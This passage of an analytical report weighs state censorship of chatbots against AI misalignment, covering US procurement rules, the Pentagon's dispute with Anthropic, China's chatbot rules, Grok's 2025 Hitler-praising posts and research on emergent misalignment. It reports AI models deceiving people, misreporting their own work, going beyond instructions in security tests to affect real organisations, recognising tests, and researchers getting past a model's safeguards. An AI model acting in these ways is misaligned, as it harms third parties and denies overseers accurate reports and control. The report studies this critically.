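How far the order affects other users depends on how companies comply. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that the training has to conform, and developers generally train one expensive model and sell it to everybody. But a company can also give federal customers their own system prompt, and several already sell separate government versions. A separate prompt would cost much less than retraining and would leave the public chatbot unchanged.

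### Where buying becomes coercion

American law lets the government choose what it buys, but in 2013 the Supreme Court limited the conditions it can attach to funding. The case involved groups that took federal money to fight AIDS. Congress could decide what the money was for, but it could not require the groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that controlled what they said outside the programme. By analogy, an agency can specify how its own chatbot answers, but it would have a weaker legal case for demanding changes to the chatbot the company sells to everyone else.

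A separate test applies to jawboning, in which officials informally pressure private companies to act against speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but may not threaten to use their legal powers to coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. In that case, the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it.

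Missouri came closer to that line than the federal order did. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some chatbots had put Trump last. Bailey suggested that this might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, and he demanded internal documents about how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

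Bailey was acting as a law enforcement official, not a customer. He threatened legal trouble over an answer that was a matter of opinion, since no fact settles which president was worst on antisemitism. His letters fit this report's definition of state-driven censorship better than anything the Biden administration is known to have done about Gemini, but they are evidence only of an attempt, not of an effect on any model.

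Bailey's office had itself sued the Biden administration for pressuring social media companies to remove posts. It lost at the Supreme Court in 2024 because the plaintiffs could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Anyone who says the federal order has changed chatbots would likewise have to show that the order, rather than the companies' own decisions, caused the change.

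### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order. OpenAI published its test on 9 October 2025, when it was still unclear how a company could comply, as Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Anthropic followed on 13 November, about three weeks after Sacks accused it of promoting woke AI. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign.

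OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways. On immigration, the wordings ran from an angry liberal question about "racist border militarization" to an angry conservative one about an invasion. Another OpenAI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of bias, such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst score was 0.138. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions produced the most bias.

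Anthropic uses paired prompts to measure even-handedness, making the same request from two opposing sides and comparing the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care, and then to argue that the act weakens it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score. A separate measure counts how often the model refuses.

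Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and two Claude models scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. These figures are a year old, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Anthropic still includes a section on political even-handedness in the documents it publishes with new models.

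Each company tested its own products and used its own model as the grader. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. It also published results in which two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. But Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct the Claude models to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the set-up may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

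The method also doesn't measure accuracy. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism would score as perfectly even-handed, though only one claim is true. The order's two principles can conflict in the same way, and neither Trump nor Vought explained which should take priority.

It is hard to credit the order with the results. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after Trump signed the order, too soon for it to have shaped most of the model's training. Anthropic says it has trained Claude towards political balance since early 2024. The critics' best evidence is that after the order, and shortly before publishing its test, Anthropic updated the system prompt for Claude's public app with instructions on even-handedness. That change affected ordinary users, but Anthropic did not attribute it to the order and had commercial reasons to want conservatives to trust its product.

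### China's rules for chatbots

China exercises direct state control over generative AI, which must uphold "core socialist values" and go through an approval process. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how developers should test their models. They must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those they sample. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

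In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to give shorter and less accurate replies. Some of this difference could come from training on text that censors had filtered, but the gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that developers also intervened deliberately.

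The American order has no approval process or quota of refusals, and it does not apply to companies that do not sell to the government. Companies in the United States can legally offer a chatbot that calls Trump the worst president in history. The order is a weak form of state pressure, and its main danger is that a later administration could rewrite its principles and enforce the new ones through the same procurement process.

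### The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon did far more than choose its supplier. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon said that mass surveillance was illegal and that it had no interest in it. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

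Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two statutes. The two courts reached different decisions.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

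On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

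Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

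"Censorship" is an awkward word for this dispute, because nobody in it was trying to change what Claude says about history or politics. If Lin is right, the government punished a company for its own speech, which the First Amendment forbids whatever the company sells. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon protected itself from a supplier that might withhold its product at a bad moment. On either reading, the episode bears on the surveillance half of Sacks's warning, because a company refused to let the state use its model for mass surveillance of Americans, and the state tried to cut it off from much of its business.

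The June export controls are harder to classify. Anthropic released two versions of a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. It wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

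The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Elizabeth Nolan Brown wrote in Reason that the move "sure looks like payback" for the Pentagon dispute. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), so retaliation is less likely to have been the only motive.

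The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to future models whose new capabilities matter for national security. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, which the June directive lacked. The directive gave officials the leverage a licensing office would have, but the known change to Fable 5 was a new security filter. The filter blocks the technique Amazon found, and it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

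## Grok's July 2025 failure and the evidence on misalignment

Elon Musk thinks an AI system becomes dangerous when its developers force it to say false things. If he is right, censorship can cause misalignment, so the two dangers that Sacks and Anthropic rank against each other are connected. In July 2025, his company xAI told Grok to be less politically correct, and the chatbot began praising Hitler. The episode is weak evidence for Musk's theory, because nothing in xAI's account of it involves training Grok to lie. Laboratory research supports a narrower version of the theory.

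### Musk's argument

In a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, Musk proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT, reasoning that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, 2023). He also complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and called for regulation.

In May 2024 Musk said that AI systems "should not be taught to lie". Space Today reported his comparison to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL killed the astronauts because it had been forced to lie. In a podcast interview covered by Newsio (2025), he said "you can make an AI go insane" by forcing it to believe things that aren't true.

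Those are separate claims, though Musk moves between them. A model that has learned to lie gives answers that conflict with its own information, while a model with false beliefs may report them sincerely and still reason from them to a bad conclusion. The experiments described below suggest that the difference matters a good deal.

In March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%. He gave no calculation for either figure, so they show how worried he is but are weak evidence of the actual risk.

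Musk therefore doesn't rank censorship above misalignment. He most fears an AI that destroys people, and he objects to dishonest training partly because he thinks it leads to that outcome. His argument applies no matter who orders the lie, and he usually directs it at companies such as OpenAI, which he thinks slant their models by choice.

Sacks endorsed the argument on a Politico podcast in May 2026. Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* reported him saying that if people teach an AI to lie, it "can lie to us about what it's doing". He was less pessimistic than Musk about AI in general and did not change his ranking of the dangers. But the endorsement is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply to Clark that AI does not come up with its own objective. A model that deceives people about its own actions is doing something its users never asked for,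 and Sacks now accepts that ordinary training decisions could produce such a model.

### What happened to Grok

In June 2025, Musk promised to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked users of X, his social network, for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training material. Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

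On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. That holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

A further update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok linked people with Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and in a later reply it described rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Users had baited Grok into some of these replies, but in others it brought up the Nazis unprompted. xAI switched off its replies after 16 hours.

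Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised and gave a fuller account late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) sets out. The update of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Engineers ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, and blamed three:

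- Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The company removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new prompt.

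### Why it happened

Critics of Musk blame the removal of "woke" limits. They have some evidence, since the weekend prompt and one of the three old lines encouraged Grok to offend. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that making a chatbot more politically incorrect will produce "a flood of politically incorrect posts". But the other two lines have no political content. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would cause trouble in a thread full of extremists even if the chatbot's defaults were progressive. A less "woke" chatbot also doesn't have to behave like this. Grok 4, which Musk launched the day after the posts, did well in Anthropic's test of even-handedness that November.

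A better explanation is that small changes to a prompt can have large effects that developers do not foresee. xAI says it meant to make Grok blunt and entertaining, but Grok ended up recommending Hitler. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, although part of the episode was misuse, because trolls baited Grok into giving the answers they wanted. Google's failure with Gemini was similar, though the politics were opposite. In both cases, the developer wrote a crude general instruction, and the system applied it where a sensible employee would not have.

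Grok had already shown this weakness in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change presumably wanted to influence answers about South Africa, not answers to unrelated questions.

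The owner's views also mattered. Musk chose the direction of the overhaul and advertised it, but some of his influence was less direct. Soon after Grok 4 came out, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that when the model was asked what it thought, it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. An owner with well-known views may therefore influence a model without giving an order.

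The clearest attempt at censorship came in February 2025. Users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee, said Musk was not involved and reversed the change. Musk was then working for Trump's government, but there is no sign that any official asked for the instruction. The case is still a problem for Sacks's ranking, because his argument that whoever shapes the models shapes what people believe applies equally to a private owner. Here a company briefly protected its owner and the president from criticism without any law, contract or threat.

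### Federal purchases of Grok

On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok's posts praising Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine days later, Trump signed the order on ideological neutrality, which did not include the posts among its examples of bias.

Civilian agencies hesitated more. Wired reported that the General Services Administration dropped xAI from a planned set of deals after the posts. It later reported that the White House had told the agency to put Grok back. In September the agency announced that any federal department could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. In December the Pentagon said it would add Grok to the AI platform its staff use.

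These purchases can reasonably be defended. xAI admitted the fault and fixed it within days, and the order gives vendors time to fix a violation. The budget office also had not yet written its detailed rules when agencies made most of these decisions. But a fair buyer would be as patient with a company whose chatbot made an embarrassing mistake in the other direction, and the order's preamble still mentioned the Gemini pictures 17 months after Google withdrew them.

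### Does teaching a model to lie make it dangerous?

The research most directly relevant to Musk's theory is on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

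The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice, praise for Nazi leaders, and claims that AI should enslave humans.

The controls are the most informative part of the experiment. In its account of the experiment, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code in the teaching examples had the same flaws, but the assistant no longer appeared to be harming someone who trusted it.

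OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They looked for a mechanism by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found several patterns associated with misaligned characters. One of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, later found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

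xAI traced Grok's MechaHitler behaviour to instructions, which it could delete, whereas emergent misalignment comes from changing a model through training. MechaHitler's similarity to these villains shows at most that Grok already had a villainous persona that instructions could bring out.

Insecure code is also quite different from a political lie. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came much closer to testing Musk's claim. They trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with no harmful content, sorted by how wrong the answers were. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time. The most absurd mathematics raised that to more than 60%. After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still favoured the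 right ones on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then trained models on single false facts about recent events, using two kinds of data. One came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent description caused less misalignment than the bare assertions. With the bare assertions, misalignment correlated closely with how strongly the model still represented the truth (0.96 on one set of test questions).

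Musk's 2024 warning about teaching AI to lie has decent experimental support. The evidence for his later warning, about forcing AI to believe falsehoods, is weaker, since the models that came closest to believing the falsehood were usually better behaved. Censorship may therefore be hard to detect from a model's behaviour. A censor who orders a model to contradict what it has learned may cause erratic behaviour that people notice, but one who also rewrites the surrounding history may get a polite and reliable model that is wrong about the past.

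Chinese developers have trained models to follow the official line for years, yet DeepSeek is not known for recommending Hitler or urging users to harm themselves. That counts against the strongest form of Musk's claim, that any enforced falsehood makes a model dangerous. The comparison with Grok is loose, though, because many of DeepSeek's restricted answers are refusals rather than falsehoods.

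### From lies to political slant

Musk and Sacks apply the argument to "woke" AI, which requires a further step, because a slanted answer need not be false. Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers were false, but a model can take a side by recommending a carbon tax without saying anything untrue. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained for honesty will correct misinformation, and will look biased if one side repeats that misinformation more often.

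A political slant in training data can spread to unrelated topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Each model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and even taste in culture then shifted in the same direction as its training data. The right-leaning model gave unsolicited extreme views in 28% of its answers to open questions about social groups, while the original model gave none. The left-leaning model became more likely to argue for political violence.

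One training set closely resembles what Sacks calls a DEI layer. It had 50 answers to workplace questions, written like a human-resources consultant's, that recast individual complaints as systemic problems, and it too shifted the model on unrelated topics. Sacks could fairly cite this as evidence that a small amount of DEI training has wide effects. But a model trained on right-leaning musical tastes did worse than either economics model, giving extreme answers to 51% of the open questions. Musk's plan to train Grok on politically incorrect posts carries the same risk as the training he complains about, and the false claims in those replies would have increased it.

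The researchers acknowledge a weakness in these experiments. They fine-tuned models on a few hundred examples of a single kind, whereas companies train large commercial models on varied data, of which a slanted batch would be a tiny part. Graham and colleagues found that the shift survived when they mixed in neutral material, and that a more conversational style weakened it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues write that it remains unclear how realistic the original kind of emergent misalignment is. Although the results are good evidence of a mechanism, they are a poor guide to how often it operates in products people use.

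### Misalignment in the leading models in 2026

The fear that an AI might lie about its actions no longer depends on small experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that it could fail to accurately report what it had done.

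Sacks warned in May about almost exactly this kind of deception, but he proposed political training as the cause, and nothing OpenAI has said connects the two. A model can learn to misreport its work if its training rewards reports that look successful, much as Clark's boat agent learned to collect points instead of racing. If models more often learn deception this way, removing all ideology from the training data would leave most of the problem in place.

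Sacks and other sceptics reply that laboratory tests are contrived and that no catastrophe has followed. But some tests have since had consequences outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

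Anthropic disclosed four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, that offer the sceptics more support. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave it internet access. A model that attacks a real network because it was told the network is fake has made a mistake, but it has not necessarily pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. The incidents show that tests can cause harm outside the test environment, but the search suggests that harm this severe is rare, at least in the transcripts Anthropic searched.

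In August 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, the problem Clark had raised a year earlier. METR, an outside evaluation group, published its assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

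METR's reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were less reassured by the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though METR says the company made no redactions and that no conclusion changed.

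The METR review weakens the argument from the absence of catastrophe. If today's models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enormous damage, we would expect a clean record whether or not their goals are sound. The record is evidence against predictions of disaster from models at the present level, but much weaker evidence about stronger models, which may be getting closer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
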